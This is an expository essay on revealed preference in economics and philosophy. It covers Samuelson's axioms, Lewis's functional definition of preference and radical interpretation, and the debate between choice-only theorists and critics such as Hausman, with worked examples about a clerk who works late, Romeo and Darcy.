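# Revealed preferences as part of a larger model of a person

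## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A revealed preference is a preference that an observer attributes to someone based on their choices. The term comes from economics, where it began in 1938 as part of a theory of what consumers buy, and people now also use it outside economics when they argue about what somebody "really" wants. Choices can seem better evidence than words because choosing usually means giving something up. But the same choice can come from quite different wants, depending on what else is true of the person. One response is that preferences have meaning only as part of a larger model of the person, an account of how beliefs, preferences, abilities, habits and circumstances together produce behaviour. On this view, anyone who says what a person really wants must also be ready to say what that person would do in different circumstances.

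Tom Stafford gives an everyday example of the dispute in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*. He imagines telling a friend that he loves classical music, while the friend opens Stafford's Spotify account and finds that his most played artist is Taylor Swift, at 847 hours in the past year. His claim to love classical music is his stated preference, and his listening record is his revealed preference. Stafford notes that economists hold revealed preferences in high regard, but the example leaves open which music he likes.

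The 847 hours in the log come to more than two hours a day, but the log doesn't show who was listening or why. His daughter might use the account, or he might play pop to drown out the neighbours and save the concertos for evenings when he can listen properly. The log would be the same in either case. His stated preference needs interpretation too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains that an observer can treat what people say they prefer as one more piece of behaviour, or as a report from someone with privileged access to their own mind. A man who would like to seem cultivated has a motive to say "classical", so taking him at his word requires a judgement about his candour.

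### What Samuelson was after

Economists took up revealed preference to address a problem in their own theory, not to catch people out. *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Paul Samuelson's Nobel lecture (1970), describes the problem. Economists held that people act to maximise their utility, meaning their satisfaction, but nobody could measure satisfaction or even define it properly. When critics asked what utility was, Austrian economists ended up answering that people would not have behaved as they did unless it maximised their satisfaction. Samuelson reduces this to "people do what they do", and admits to exaggerating only a little.

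Vilfredo Pareto had already argued that since no one could measure amounts of pleasure, social scientists should confine themselves to rankings, which record that a person prefers one thing to another but not by how much. In 1938 Samuelson went further. He proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) and defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states.

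In the lecture, the theory starts from the more practical question of what the assumption of maximising rules out. If a shopper with a limited income buys the basket she likes best among those she can afford, some patterns of purchases should never occur, and an economist who finds one has refuted the assumption. The test needs only two shopping trips. The idea came to Samuelson in an argument with one of his teachers.

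Some invented figures show how it works. In the first week apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and a shopper buys one apple and four pears, for 9. She could have had four apples and one pear for 6. In the second week the prices swap round. Now she buys the four apples and one pear, again for 9, although the basket she bought last time would cost her only 6. Each week she has turned down a basket that she could have had with money to spare, and it is the very basket she picks in the other week. If taking the dearer basket when the cheaper one was there for the asking shows a preference, she prefers each basket to the other, and no ranking allows that. Write p₁ and q₁ for the first week's prices and quantities, p₂ and q₂ for the second week's, and p₁·q₂ for what the second basket would have cost at the first week's prices. A maximising shopper can never show both

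p₁·q₂ < p₁·q₁ and p₂·q₁ < p₂·q₂.

This is one form of the weak axiom of revealed preference. Over three or more trips, a shopper's choices can be inconsistent even if no two of them contradict each other. She might take basket A when she could afford B, B when she could afford C, and C when she could afford A. Samuelson conjectured that ruling out such cycles, however long, would be enough to make the choices fit a single consistent scale. He could not prove it, even with help from leading mathematicians, and he left the material out of the published version. Hendrik Houthakker proved it in 1950, and economists call the rule against these cycles the strong axiom.

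Scholars dispute how far all this amounts to one theory. In *The Foundation of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory*, Stanley Wong challenges the beliefs that Samuelson completed the programme and that his contributions to it agree with one another. The 1938 proposal certainly differs from the question in the lecture. An economist can run the test on the apples and pears without any opinion on whether preferences are states of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists never adopted Samuelson's more radical proposal to do away with mental states.

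### From choices to an ordering

The method does not depend on prices. Wolfgang Schwarz describes its general form in *Objects of revealed preference*. We ask what an agent would choose from a range of goods, and if she would choose X when Y was also available, we say that she prefers X to Y. If her dispositions to choose satisfy certain formal constraints, a utility function can represent them by assigning a greater value to X than to Y whenever she prefers X. Economists who give this account then take this function to be her true utility function, the measure of how much she values each good.

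The word "would" matters here. The formal starting point is a choice function, which specifies the options an agent would not rule out on each possible menu drawn from a set of options. Ten options give 1,013 menus with at least two items, and hardly anyone will face more than a handful of them. An ordering of ten options that rests on a full choice function therefore rests mostly on choices the person has never made.

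Under the weak axiom for menus, if an agent chooses X from a menu that also contains Y, then she never chooses Y and rules out X from a menu containing both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of someone who violates it. A visitor stays at a friend's house for a cup of tea when the alternative is to go home. On the next visit the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, and the visitor leaves in a hurry. No ordering of tea, home and cocaine fits both choices. If he preferred tea to going home, he should have stayed the second time; if he preferred going home, he should have left the first time; and if he was indifferent between them, he should have found both acceptable on both occasions, which he did not.

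Yet the visitor is easy to understand. He learned something about his friend from the offer, and tea in that house was no longer quite what he had wanted. An economist can preserve the ordering by listing "tea with a friend who offers cocaine" as a separate option, so that the two visits no longer conflict. But that description comes from a guess about what the visitor learned and what he minds, not from the record of choices alone. Such guesses need some limit. If every awkward choice can be explained by adding a new option, no pattern of behaviour can count as inconsistent, and the theory again amounts to saying that people do what they do.

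### The claim in five premises

On 16 April 2019 Jessica Taylor, who writes the blog Unstable Ontology, shared her essay "Conditional revealed preference" on the discussion forum LessWrong. In her own summary, she argues that a claim about someone's actual values should predict what they would do in substantially different situations as well as in their current one, for instance if they had different information or different expectations about how others behave. Real people with ordinary limits could find themselves in these situations, and Taylor uses this to distinguish her proposal from coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they were much better informed.

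A comment below the post concluded that "real preferences" are one functional part of a larger model of people, and that this model must let us reason about counterfactuals. People use "real preferences" to mean what a person actually wants, as opposed to what they say they want or what a single choice suggests. A functional definition identifies a state by its causes, its effects and how it works together with other states. "Pump" is a functional term because it covers anything that pumps. A counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if circumstances were different. The commenter advised anyone who wants to infer preferences to make sure that the larger model is good. A good model in this sense is highly predictive, but it also has whatever makes talk of preferences a good idea in the first place, and "maybe" some similarity to our intuitive model of people.

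That is a lot to pack into two or three sentences. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Choices reveal preferences only together with assumptions about the rest of the person.
2. The part that real preferences play in a model of a person therefore fixes what "real preferences" means.
3. A claim about someone's preferences must hold in counterfactual situations as well as in the actual one.
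4. Inferred preferences are only as good as the model behind them.
5. A good model does more than predict behaviour accurately, and it stays near the intuitive picture of people.

The support for premise 1 varies in strength. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* opens with an example in which Alice orders a boxed lunch containing an eggplant sandwich. If no other box had an eggplant sandwich, she probably likes them a lot. If hers was also the only box with a cookie, she may have no particular feelings about eggplant. This example requires only that an observer know what else was on the menu, which an economist who works with choice functions records anyway. Choices that depend on beliefs are harder to interpret. A choice between two pieces of candy may reflect little besides a liking for one of them, but a choice of what to study depends, as the Stanford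 Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, on what the student believes each course will lead to. Somebody who enrols in law school in the mistaken belief that lawyers work short hours has not revealed a preference for long hours. Ordinary observers also seem to allow for human failings. In one of the experiments on inverse decision-making, participants did not expect the people whose choices they saw to maximise utility perfectly.

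A hypothetical example illustrates the other premises. A clerk stays at the office until eight every evening. She may like the work, or she may want to go home but fear being the first to leave. She may also stay out of habit, having once had a reason and not thought about it since. Her hours are the same in all three cases, so observing another month of identical evenings wouldn't show which explanation is right.

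These explanations differ in what the clerk would do on evenings that have not happened. Suppose her colleagues began to leave earlier, or she learned that her manager doesn't notice who leaves first. If she stays late out of fear, she would then go home. If she likes the work, she would stay. If she stays out of habit, she would probably stay too, at least until a holiday or a change of office broke the routine. Taylor mentions these kinds of change, in what a person knows and in what she expects of others. To say that the clerk would really rather be at her desk is to predict what she would do on such evenings, as premise 3 requires.

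The clerk also shows what can go wrong under premise 4. An observer might have a model that omits fear of colleagues' opinion, and assume that anyone still in the building at eight wants to be there. Each further late evening would then make the observer more confident that the clerk loves her job. More data of the same kind cannot correct this mistake, because it lies in the model used to interpret the data.

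If a clerk stays at the office in the evening because she always has, it is unclear whether she prefers the office to her home. Her habit could count as a kind of want or as something that gets in the way of what she wants. It is not obvious that anything she does or could do would settle which description is right. If nothing would, choosing between them requires some standard besides predictive success. Premise 5 is that such a standard exists.

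Someone who accepts only part of this argument is most likely to accept premise 1 and reject premise 2. Premise 1 is about evidence, specifically what an observer needs to know to learn anything from a choice, while premise 2 is about meaning. A nurse who reads a mercury thermometer relies on assumptions about mercury and glass, but nobody concludes that temperature is part of the theory of thermometers. Similarly, a defender of the choice-only view, which says that preferences are nothing more than patterns in actual or possible choices, can accept premise 1 as good advice about interpreting evidence without accepting premise 2. They can even grant premise 3, since "possible choices" already includes the evenings that never happened. The "therefore" in premise 2 thus needs its own argument.

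Anyone who accepts premise 1 has little reason to reject premise 4. Premise 5 is less certain, and the commenter is right to qualify its last part with "maybe". A model might predict every time the clerk leaves, in any circumstances, from the state of her nervous system and the layout of the building. It would then pass the test in premise 3, but it might contain nothing that anyone would recognise as wanting to go home.

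## Preferences defined by their role in a model of a person

Premise 2 is about what "preference" means, so it needs a theory of how such words get their meaning. The usual proposal is that people can learn what a new word means from a theory that uses it, even without a definition. This idea goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician of the 1920s, and the American philosopher David Lewis later gave it its standard form.

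Lewis (1972) explains this in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* with a murder in a country house. A detective tells the assembled guests a long story in which X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr. Body, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. He never says who X, Y and Z are, but the guests can follow him because "X" just means whoever did the things that X does in the story. He could have dropped the names and begun "There are three people such that ..." If the guests then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, it follows logically that X is Plum.

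Lewis thinks words for mental states work like the detective's letters. The story they come from is folk psychology, the everyday way of explaining people by their beliefs, wants, feelings and abilities.

### A theory in four sentences

The full theory would be very long, but a toy version is enough to show the method:

1. Someone who has seen an action lead to an outcome usually believes that it leads there.
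2. Someone who has gone without rest usually prefers outcomes with rest to outcomes without it.
3. Someone who has practised an action usually has the ability to perform it.
4. Someone who believes that one action leads to A and another to B, prefers A to B, and has the ability to perform either action usually chooses the one that she believes leads to A.

Choosing an action here means only performing it rather than the other, so "choice" belongs with "rest" and "practise" among the words we understand beforehand. The words to define are "belief", "preference" and "ability". Write the whole theory as one long sentence, T[belief, preference, ability], and then put a variable in place of each of the three words. The result, T[x, y, z], begins: "Seeing an action lead to an outcome usually puts a person in state x with regard to that action and that outcome ..." With "there are" in front, it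 becomes what philosophers call the Ramsey sentence of the theory:

∃x ∃y ∃z T[x, y, z]

None of the three words occurs in it, yet it supports every prediction about behaviour that the original theory supported. Lewis adds the assumption that only one set of states fits, and this gives the definition:

⟨belief, preference, ability⟩ = the one triple ⟨x, y, z⟩ such that T[x, y, z].

Preference, the second member of that triple, is the state that lack of rest tends to turn towards rest, and that combines with the other two states to produce a choice. Lewis treats belief as one state that relates a person to many propositions, much as temperature relates objects to numbers. Preference can work the same way, so the model doesn't need a separate variable for each thing a person might prefer.

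Four sentences are far too few to single out anything in a real person. Lewis would collect all the platitudes about the mind that everybody knows and knows that everybody else knows, and require only that most of them be true. In a later paper, *Reduction of Mind* (1994), he compares this shared knowledge to our knowledge of grammar. People can tell whether an explanation of someone's behaviour follows the rules, but they cannot list them.

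This is a separate argument for premise 2. The definition of "preference" includes the general theory in which the word has a role, with its platitude that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they prefer. It leaves out most of what an observer assumes when interpreting a particular choice, such as who was using the Spotify account, just as the definition of "temperature" leaves out the mercury in a thermometer.

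The argument depends on whether "preference" works like "X". Lewis calls it a myth that anyone introduced mental words as terms of a new theory. His working hypothesis is that they mean what they would mean if the myth were true. He admits that he has not tested this, and his one piece of evidence is that the platitudes sound true by definition. This support is modest, since the choice-only view also ties preference to choice by definition and so can explain at least some of the evidence. The two views differ over what Lewis calls the resolute deceiver, a person who would act in all circumstances as if his mental states were other than they are. Lewis can allow for such a person because his definition refers to what a state typically does, and the deceiver is not typical.

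### How belief and preference offset each other

Only the fourth sentence of the toy theory connects mental states with choice, and it involves belief, preference and ability together, so a choice never tests a preference on its own. Suppose that, apart from what her colleagues think, the clerk who stays at the office until eight values an evening at home 6 units more than an evening at her desk. One observer assumes that she sees an 80% chance that leaving first would harm her reputation and that she would count the harm as a loss of 10, which makes the expected loss 0.8 × 10 = 8. Another assumes that she sees only a 20% chance of harm but would count it as a loss of 40, which makes the expected loss 0.2 × 40 = 8. Since 8 is more than 6, both observers expect her to stay.

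A longer record of a person's preferences may not reveal which propositions she thinks more likely. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, examine the theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which preferences settle only the product of a proposition's probability and its utility. Even if a woman called Karla has perfectly consistent preferences, different probability functions can represent them equally well, provided that the utilities change to match. One proposition might be that it will snow in London in December 2020 and Karla will have a successful career. Another might be that it will snow in Copenhagen that month and she will have a successful career. Karla may well think one of these more likely, but her preferences in Jeffrey's framework do not show which.

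A change in the clerk's beliefs that both observers recognise might help. Suppose the manager announces that he will mark down anyone who leaves early, on an evening when her sister is visiting and home is worth 20. If the clerk is now certain of the harm, the first observer expects her to accept a loss of 10 and go home, and the second expects her to stay and avoid a loss of 40. But if she goes home, the second observer can still say that she only half believed the manager. Lewis makes the general point in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that an interpreter can assign the wrong content to a state and make up for it with another wrong assignment elsewhere.

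### Interpreting a whole person

If each attribution can offset another, something has to limit the combinations. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) looks for those limits by imagining that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including how he would have moved if things had been different. We don't yet know anything about what Karl believes, wants or means by his words. Lewis proposes six principles by which the physical facts settle the mental ones. He doesn't intend them as a method for getting to know people.

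Two of these principles directly concern preferences. Under the Rationalization Principle, an interpreter should credit Karl with beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, raising it should have at least as much expected utility as anything else he could have done. Both accounts of the clerk satisfy this principle.

The Principle of Charity can help to choose between these accounts. Under this principle, an interpreter should credit Karl with the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given the life he has led. In Lewis's improved version, the same method of learning should lead from our evidence to our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to his, and the same basic values should underlie our desires and his. The match need only be approximate, because upbringing can teach a person to like raw eel. If the clerk has worked for three years under a manager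 who never remarks on who leaves first, she has little reason to put the danger at 80%. Charity then favours the account in which she thinks harm is unlikely but would mind it very much, as long as minding it that much is intelligible.

The remaining four principles link Karl's mind to his language:

- Truthfulness: his attitudes to speech should fit a convention of truthfulness among the people he talks to.
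- Generativity: the rules that give his sentences their meanings should be finite and preferably simple.
- Manifestation: what he is disposed to say should normally show what he believes.
- Triangle: his beliefs and desires should be the same whether the interpreter states them in Karl's language or in our own.

Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, approached the problem through language. Which sentences a person accepts depends on what she believes and what the sentences mean to her. If the clerk says "I'm a workaholic", she may believe that she works compulsively, or she may think the word means "conscientious". As Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain, Davidson proposed that an interpreter start by observing which of two sentences a speaker would rather have true, without knowing what either one means. From patterns in these preferences, the interpreter identifies a connective that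 means "not both", and uses it to construct "and", "or" and the other connectives. The interpreter then uses Jeffrey's theory to work out the speaker's degrees of belief, and so which sentences she holds true. The last step is to apply charity, assigning meanings that make as many of those sentences true as possible.

Davidson also thought consistency is part of what preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his comparison with length. If "longer than" were not transitive, so that A could be longer than B and B longer than C without A being longer than C, it would be unclear what a number for length measured. He says we must try to interpret "preferred to" as transitive too.

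Lewis doubts that Davidson's approach, as it stood in 1974, makes enough use of what people do apart from speaking. He would treat speech as one kind of behaviour among others and work out a person's beliefs and desires before interpreting their language. Both approaches require the interpreter to be charitable, which raises the question of whose standards to apply. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson remark that three charitable interpreters with different beliefs and desires will undoubtedly interpret the same person differently. In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, McGinn denies that anyone needs Davidson's charity to ascribe beliefs. If interpretation were charitable by its nature, he argues, sceptical worries about the external world would not even arise, and that is absurd. His objection leaves open whether an interpreter must find people's desires sensible.

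Lewis accepts some indeterminacy. When a compulsive thief has confused desires, for instance, no interpretation fits every principle, and several compromises are equally good. But he does not accept that two different interpretations could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he writes, this would show that "we have not yet found all the constraints". He calls this a credo, and it is more a statement of confidence than an argument.

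### What kind of thing a preference would be

People who agree on all this can still disagree about what a preference is. On the inner-state reading, it is a real state of the person, probably of the brain, and its role picks it out as the story picks out Plum. On the useful-description reading, preferences are more like lines of longitude, which help sailors say true things even though there are no such lines in the sea. This is close to Daniel Dennett's view that beliefs and desires are patterns that help observers predict behaviour. On the best-model reading, for a person to have a preference is simply for the best interpretation of that person to include it.

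Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, attributes the best-model reading to Davidson and argues that commentators are wrong to attribute it to Lewis, who called himself "a robust realist about beliefs and desires". Lewis gave them some cause by saying, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), that the best scheme of interpretation is "ipso facto correct". But he meant a scheme that identifies attitudes with physical states for all of the same kind as Karl, the person being interpreted. He compared Karl to a mass-produced calculator. If a hardware state counts as storing a particular number in calculators of that model, it counts as storing that number in a defective one too, even if the defect stops the state from having its usual effects.

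Suppose the clerk has a brain state that makes almost everyone else leave work as soon as they can but, through some rare fault, would not have that effect on her in any circumstances. On Lewis's version of the inner-state reading, she would rather be at home. On the useful-description reading, there is no point in saying so, because "she prefers the office" correctly predicts what she does every evening. On the best-model reading, the answer depends on whom the model covers. The best model of the clerk alone would have her prefer the office, while the best model of human beings in general would have her prefer home.

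In another version of the case, nothing inside the clerk plays the role of a preference. She has only a few hundred separate routines, such as one for the coat and one for the lift, which together produce the same behaviour as a liking for the office would. On the inner-state reading, she has no preference here unless the routines as a whole come close enough to filling that role. On the best-model reading, she prefers the office if the best model describes her that way.

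Whether preferences are useful descriptions of a person or parts of the best model of her matters when observers have different purposes. For example, a caretaker who schedules the heating needs to know only that an employee likes to stay late, while a friend who hopes to get her to dinner needs to know that she is afraid of leaving first. Neither is mistaken if preferences are useful descriptions, but if the best model defines her preferences and includes her fear, the caretaker is wrong about what she wants.

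The LessWrong comment behind the five premises describes real preferences as part of a model, which fits the useful-description and best-model readings better. But premise 4 is a warning that a bad model gives the wrong preferences. That warning makes sense on the inner-state and best-model readings, while on the useful-description reading it means little more than that a bad model is unhelpful.

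### Circularity

The toy theory explains preference partly by belief and belief partly by preference. Ramsey's method avoids circularity by replacing all the unknown terms at once, so the finished definition contains only words we already understood. Lewis calls the result "a package deal". Simultaneous equations are similar, since neither x + y = 10 nor x − y = 2 is enough to find x, but together they give x = 6 and y = 4.

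It is harder to keep those other words free of assumptions about the mind. "The clerk stays late to protect her job" already ascribes a purpose to her. In 1974 Lewis started from raw behaviour, which included the movement of fingers but not signing a cheque. Twenty years later he gave a way to describe even a pass in football without implying that the player has a mind. The player's body moved in such a way that, if there had been a ball at his foot and a teammate at a suitable distance, the ball would have come within the teammate's reach. This would be equally true of a machine thrashing about in free fall.

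Critics see a similar circle in Lewis's use of evidence. They say he must know what Karl experiences to work out what Karl believes, but people's expectations affect what they see. Elliott replies that experiences are also part of the package, since their role includes the changes they cause in belief, and that only physical stimuli and movements constrain the package from outside. This removes the circle, but stimuli and movements then have to settle a great deal. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that Lewis says little about how an interpreter could infer a preference for tea over coffee from raw behaviour.

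### When nothing fits exactly, or several things do

Suppose the detective gets a detail wrong and says that Y went to the attic at 11:17, when it was really 11:37. Nobody did everything the story says Y did, but it would be silly to conclude that "Y" names no one. Lewis says the names refer to whoever comes nearest to fitting the story, if they come near enough. He treats "belief" and "preference" the same way, and he accepts that "near enough" is vague. A theory can be so false that its terms refer to nothing, but he thinks folk psychology is much closer to the truth than that. If it were that false, Lewis holds, none of its terms would refer to anything, so nobody could abandon belief and keep preference.

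If the clerk stays at the office out of habit, her habit only partly fits the role of a preference. It keeps her there, as a preference would, but hardly responds to what she learns. Whether she prefers the office then depends on whether that fit is close enough for the habit to count as a preference.

More than one state could also fit the role equally well. One might guide what the clerk does from hour to hour, and another what she plans for next year. In 1972 Lewis thought that a term names nothing if two things fit it equally well, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. By 1994 he was inclined to call such a term ambiguous. *Of Mice and Madmen* traces a further kind of indeterminacy to his reliance on what is typical in a population. This indeterminacy arises when the population is very large, and the paper argues that the relevant populations are large enough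 for it to arise.

### Whether people with different models disagree

If a model of a person gives "preference" its meaning, two people with different models might seem to use the word in different senses. Suppose the clerk's manager says that the clerk would rather be at work, while her friend says that she would rather be at home. On this objection, the two claims only appear to contradict each other, because the manager and the friend mean different things by "would rather."

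The objection here rests on confusing a model of one person with the general theory behind it. Lewis describes the general theory as a schema, which an interpreter turns into a theory of Karl by filling in Karl's particular beliefs, desires and meanings. Because the schema defines words like "preference", the manager and the friend can share it, fill it in differently, and really disagree about the clerk. Premise 2 needs the same correction, because the meaning of "preference" depends on its role in the general theory of people, not on an observer's detailed model of the clerk, which only describes her particular preferences.

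People may also differ over the general theory. Grüne, in *Rational Causes*, doubts that everybody shares one folk psychology. He thinks each child works out a theory of other people from experience, so adults end up with somewhat different theories and understand one another through "partial overlap, not by identity". At least on the inner-state reading, Lewis's allowance for near-fit helps here. Two people whose theories differ in detail can refer to the same state in the clerk if it comes nearest to fitting both, just as two detectives can tell slightly different stories and both be talking about Plum. On the best-model reading there is no such state to refer to, so the two people need to agree on what makes a model best. If preferences are only useful descriptions, the two may have nothing to disagree about except which description is more useful.

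Grüne concludes that social scientists should propose their own theory of preference as a conjecture and test it, rather than take one from common sense. Lewis would keep specialist findings out of the definition, "on pain of changing the subject", though he regards decision theory as a systematic account of common sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a continuing dispute about whether economists use the everyday notion of preference or a separate theoretical one.

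The dispute is hard to settle because nothing seems to determine which of a theory's assumptions help to define its terms, as *Theory-Dependent Terms* (Papineau, 1996) observes. Suppose the clerk would choose the office over the gym, the gym over home, and home over the office. Her friend says her preferences are circular. An economist who thinks transitivity is part of the meaning of "preference" replies that she has no preferences among the three. They could agree about every choice she would ever make and still have to settle how to use the word.

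## The rival view that preferences are only patterns in choice

Premise 1 holds that choices reveal preferences only together with assumptions about the rest of the person. Its most determined opponents are economists who think there is nothing behind a person's choices to reveal. On the choice-only view, if a woman takes tea whenever she could have coffee, her preference for tea is just that pattern of choices, so it isn't the reason she takes tea.

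*The Case for Mindless Economics*, by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2005), is the best-known recent defence of this view. They summarise the standard approach as one in which "the terms 'utility maximization' and 'choice' are synonymous" (quoted in Hausman 2023, *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*). The game theorist Ken Binmore is just as firm (quoted in Vredenburgh 2023, *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*). He holds that when someone called Pandora chooses b rather than a, we may say that she prefers b and assign b a larger utility, but we commit the "Causal Utility Fallacy" if we add that she chose b because of its larger utility.

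The view appeals to economists partly because they mostly have records of what people chose. If preferences are patterns in choice, nobody has to make the riskier inference from a choice to a state of mind. The view also keeps economics independent of psychology. Gul and Pesendorfer wrote against the enthusiasm for neuroeconomics, which brings brain research into economics. If economics is only about choices, a brain scan can't refute it. In a 2006 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan agrees that nobody could disprove a theorem about prime numbers by studying cats, but he complains that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to making economics a separate subject by definition.

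An economist can use Samuelson's methods, or even accept only choices as evidence, without claiming that preferences are choices. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, separates these positions and notes that the claim that preferences are choices applies only to preferences in economics. An economist who accepts that claim can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean something about her state of mind, as long as she uses the word differently at work. This restricted view doesn't contradict premise 1, which is about what people want in the ordinary sense. But if economists could predict behaviour well using preferences that didn't depend on beliefs, it would be less obvious why anyone else needs a larger model of the person.

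### Choices that nobody has made

In its strict form, the view is that a person prefers x to y if and only if she sometimes chooses x when y is available and never chooses y when x is. Hausman objects that people would then have no preferences about anything they had never had to choose. A man may prefer that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico, though he will never have a choice about it. The definition also can't account for someone who is unable to rank two options, because anything she does, even walking away, counts as a choice.

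It doesn't help to drop the first half of the definition and require only that she never choose y when x is available. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) says that he has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. Since he has never taken either one when he could have had the other, he would count as preferring each to the other.

Binmore adopts the obvious fix, which is to ask what a person would choose if given the option. Hausman replies that economists then give up the observability that made the view attractive. King Charles, for example, doesn't decide whether the United States stays in NATO, so nobody can observe his choice. Even if we imagine giving him a blue button that keeps it in and a red one that takes it out, we can't predict which he would press without knowing what he believes the buttons do.

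This reply is fair against anyone who wants economics to contain only observable things. It is weaker against someone who accepts dispositions, because a preference could be a disposition to choose, just as salt is soluble before anyone puts it in water. The problem with the buttons is more serious because it concerns belief.

### Romeo's mistake

Hausman uses Romeo's death to argue that choices don't define preferences. Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead in the Capulets' tomb. She has taken a potion that imitates death, but he doesn't know this, so he drinks poison. He could have waited for her to wake and eloped with her. If choices defined preferences, Romeo would have preferred death to eloping with Juliet. In fact he preferred eloping, but didn't know that he could.

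Less dramatic cases are common. In Guala's *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* (2019), Tony and Vincent both dine at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, while Tony would rather be at Pizza Vesuvio but believes it is closed. An observer who concluded that they had the same preference would wrongly expect Tony to keep choosing Napoli after he learned that Vesuvio was open.

An economist could reply that "preference" is a technical term, so it doesn't matter if the ordinary word doesn't fit Romeo's case. In the technical sense, Romeo does prefer death to eloping with Juliet, and his choices will never contradict each other because he will make no more of them. Christopher Clarke, another philosopher whose work Beck discusses, also treats preference in economics as a technical notion. For him, saying that someone prefers x to y just means that she would choose x in certain circumstances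 where y is available.

Hausman answers that economists may define their terms as they like, but must then use them as defined, and they don't. When Donald Trump won the presidency, shares in private prisons shot up, because Hillary Clinton had proposed closing such prisons. To explain the rise, an economist has to mention that investors wanted higher returns and that the election result changed what they expected. Yet an investor can't choose a higher return. She can only choose to buy shares in the hope of getting one.

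Game theory makes the difficulty plainer. Hausman treats Darcy's first proposal in *Pride and Prejudice* as a game in which Darcy moves first. If 3 marks each player's best outcome and 1 the worst, the game looks like this:

| Outcome | Darcy | Elizabeth |
|---|---|---|
| Darcy does not propose | 2 | 2 |
| He proposes and she accepts | 3 | 1 |
| He proposes and she refuses | 1 | 3 |

Elizabeth's refusal reveals that she would rather refuse than accept. Darcy would rather she accepted, but nothing he does can reveal this, because he never gets to choose her answer. Yet there is no game to analyse without the 3 and the 1 in his column, which represent that preference. His choice also depends on the answer he expects. He proposes because he expects her to accept. If he expected a refusal, he would stay silent, since 2 is more than 1.

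A defender of the choice-only view could say that Darcy would pick "she accepts" if the answer were up to him. That gives economists their number, but it relies on a choice he could never face. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, reaches a similar conclusion, arguing directly against Gul and Pesendorfer that standard economics has content that no general procedure for eliciting choices could reveal.

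### What economists mean by "preference"

Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, had already recommended that economists abandon the notion of revealed preference. His account starts from the conditions that economists' theories place on preferences. Two are standard axioms: a person can compare any two options, and if she prefers x to y and y to z, she prefers x to z. Hausman finds three more that economists rely on but don't always list. Her preferences don't change with the context or the other options on offer, they stay much the same over the period under study, and they determine her choice among the options she knows about.

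He doesn't claim that people meet these conditions, and he says economists readily concede the counterexamples. He asks what sort of thing could meet them even roughly, and answers that preferences are total subjective comparative evaluations. They are comparative because they rank one option against another, which a mere wish doesn't do. They are subjective because they rank the options as the person understands them. They are total because they take in everything that bears on the person's choice apart from her beliefs and the limits on what she can do. If Jill ranks two holidays by how much she would enjoy them, her evaluation is only partial unless enjoyment is all she cares about.

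Erik Angner objects that nobody carries out such an enormous comparison. Hausman replies that "total" contrasts with "partial" and does not imply careful thought. A total ranking may rest on a whim, and the person may abandon it on reflection. He also agrees that nobody has a complete ranking of everything, and regards the assumption as an idealisation that works well enough when the options are few, such as a shortlist of cars.

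This account supports premise 1, since preferences of this kind lead to choices only in combination with beliefs. But it also uses "prefer" somewhat differently from ordinary speech. The clerk stays at the office until eight because she is afraid of being the first to leave. Most people would say she would prefer to go home. In Hausman's sense she prefers to stay, because her ranking already includes the harm she fears. An economist who says she prefers to stay and a friend who says she would prefer to go home could both be right, but they would need to say which sense they meant.

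### Recovering beliefs from bets

A more ambitious answer to the case of Romeo is that an observer who needs to know his beliefs can perhaps infer them from his choices too.

A bystander in the tomb could offer Romeo a choice of two tickets, each good for the same bag of gold. The first pays out if Juliet is alive, and the second if a spinner stops on red, which has a known chance p. Romeo's degree of belief that she is alive is P, and the gold is worth u to him. He should take the first ticket if P × u is greater than p × u, and since u appears on both sides, its size makes no difference. The bystander adjusts the spinner until Romeo doesn't mind which ticket he gets, and at that point P = p. In the play, P would be close to zero. The bystander could then describe Romeo's choice as one between poison and what he takes to be a life without Juliet, and the absurd preference would disappear.

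The method works only if the gold is worth the same to Romeo whether or not Juliet is alive, which is hard to believe because he plans to die if she is dead. A less certain Romeo might put the chance that she is alive at 20%, and value the gold at 10 if she is alive and 1 if she is dead. The first ticket is then worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to him, and the spinner ticket is worth p × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1) = 2.8p. The two are equal when p is about 0.71, so the bystander would conclude that Romeo is 71% sure she is alive.

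The bystander could correct the mistake if he knew what gold was worth to Romeo in each case, but that is a fact about Romeo's preferences. Beliefs and preferences can offset each other here, as they did for the clerk, and Guala thinks the choice-only view has no satisfactory way out of the resulting circle. The same problem arises in markets. Noah Smith (2015) points out in *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* that prices alone cannot separate preferences from beliefs. A share may be cheap because investors expect little from the company or because they dislike the risk.

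An observer can try to escape the circle by solving for beliefs and preferences together, using a further assumption to fix the answer, such as that the prize is worth the same in every state of the world. But the result is a small model of a person, in which no preference can be inferred from a choice without the beliefs. A defender of the choice-only view can still say that the beliefs and preferences in the model merely summarise what the person would choose. That defender would be accepting premise 1 and giving a reason to doubt premise 2, which is about meaning.

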